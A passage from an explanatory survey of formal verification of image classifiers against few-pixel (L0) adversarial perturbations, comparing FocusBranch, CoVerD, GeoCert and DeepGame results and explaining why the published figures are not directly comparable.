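The original CoVerD proved 100 of the 740 five-pixel cases. FocusBranch's five-pixel proofs took 75 seconds on average for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones. On a network with 512 neurons, three-pixel proofs took FocusBranch 0.3 seconds and the 2025 version of CoVerD 26.6 seconds. FocusBranch is faster partly because it processes many subproblems together on a graphics processor. The time limit was much shorter than the five hours per image in CoVerD's own experiments.

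Larger networks and colour images are still difficult. On an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved eight of nine three-pixel cases in about 13 minutes each. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, it proved four of five cases in about five minutes each.

These results also give exact distances to the closest adversarial example. L0 distances are whole numbers, so if a verifier proves that three pixels aren't enough and an attack succeeds with four, the minimum is four. The table's second row has 91 fewer cases than its first, which means that the closest known adversarial example in those 91 cases changed four pixels. FocusBranch proved all 940 three-pixel cases, so four is the true minimum for all 91. In another 109 cases, the closest known example changed five pixels. At most ten of these lack a four-pixel proof, so the minimum is exactly five in at least 99 cases.

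### Comparisons on the same network

In 2019 and 2020, before α,β-CROWN existed, researchers compared GeoCert with Fast-Lip, mixed-integer solving, LayerCert and the faster plane-based method on shared networks. LayerCert used CROWN's bounds within its own search, but that doesn't show how GeoCert would compare with a current branch-and-bound verifier.

The L0 attack experiment compared DeepGame with five other tools on the same networks, but it measured only upper bounds. The two competition reports include no A* search over pixels. Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with both versions of CoVerD and a mixed-integer solver, but not with A*. So these experiments don't show how DeepGame's lower bound would compare with one from α,β-CROWN or CoVerD on the same network and image.

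The published figures aren't comparable, because they come from different networks, norms and time limits. A direct test would give DeepGame and a verifier the same image, norm and computing time, then compare the distances each proved safe. DeepGame's bound would also need a valid correction for inputs between grid points, unless the test allowed only images on the grid.
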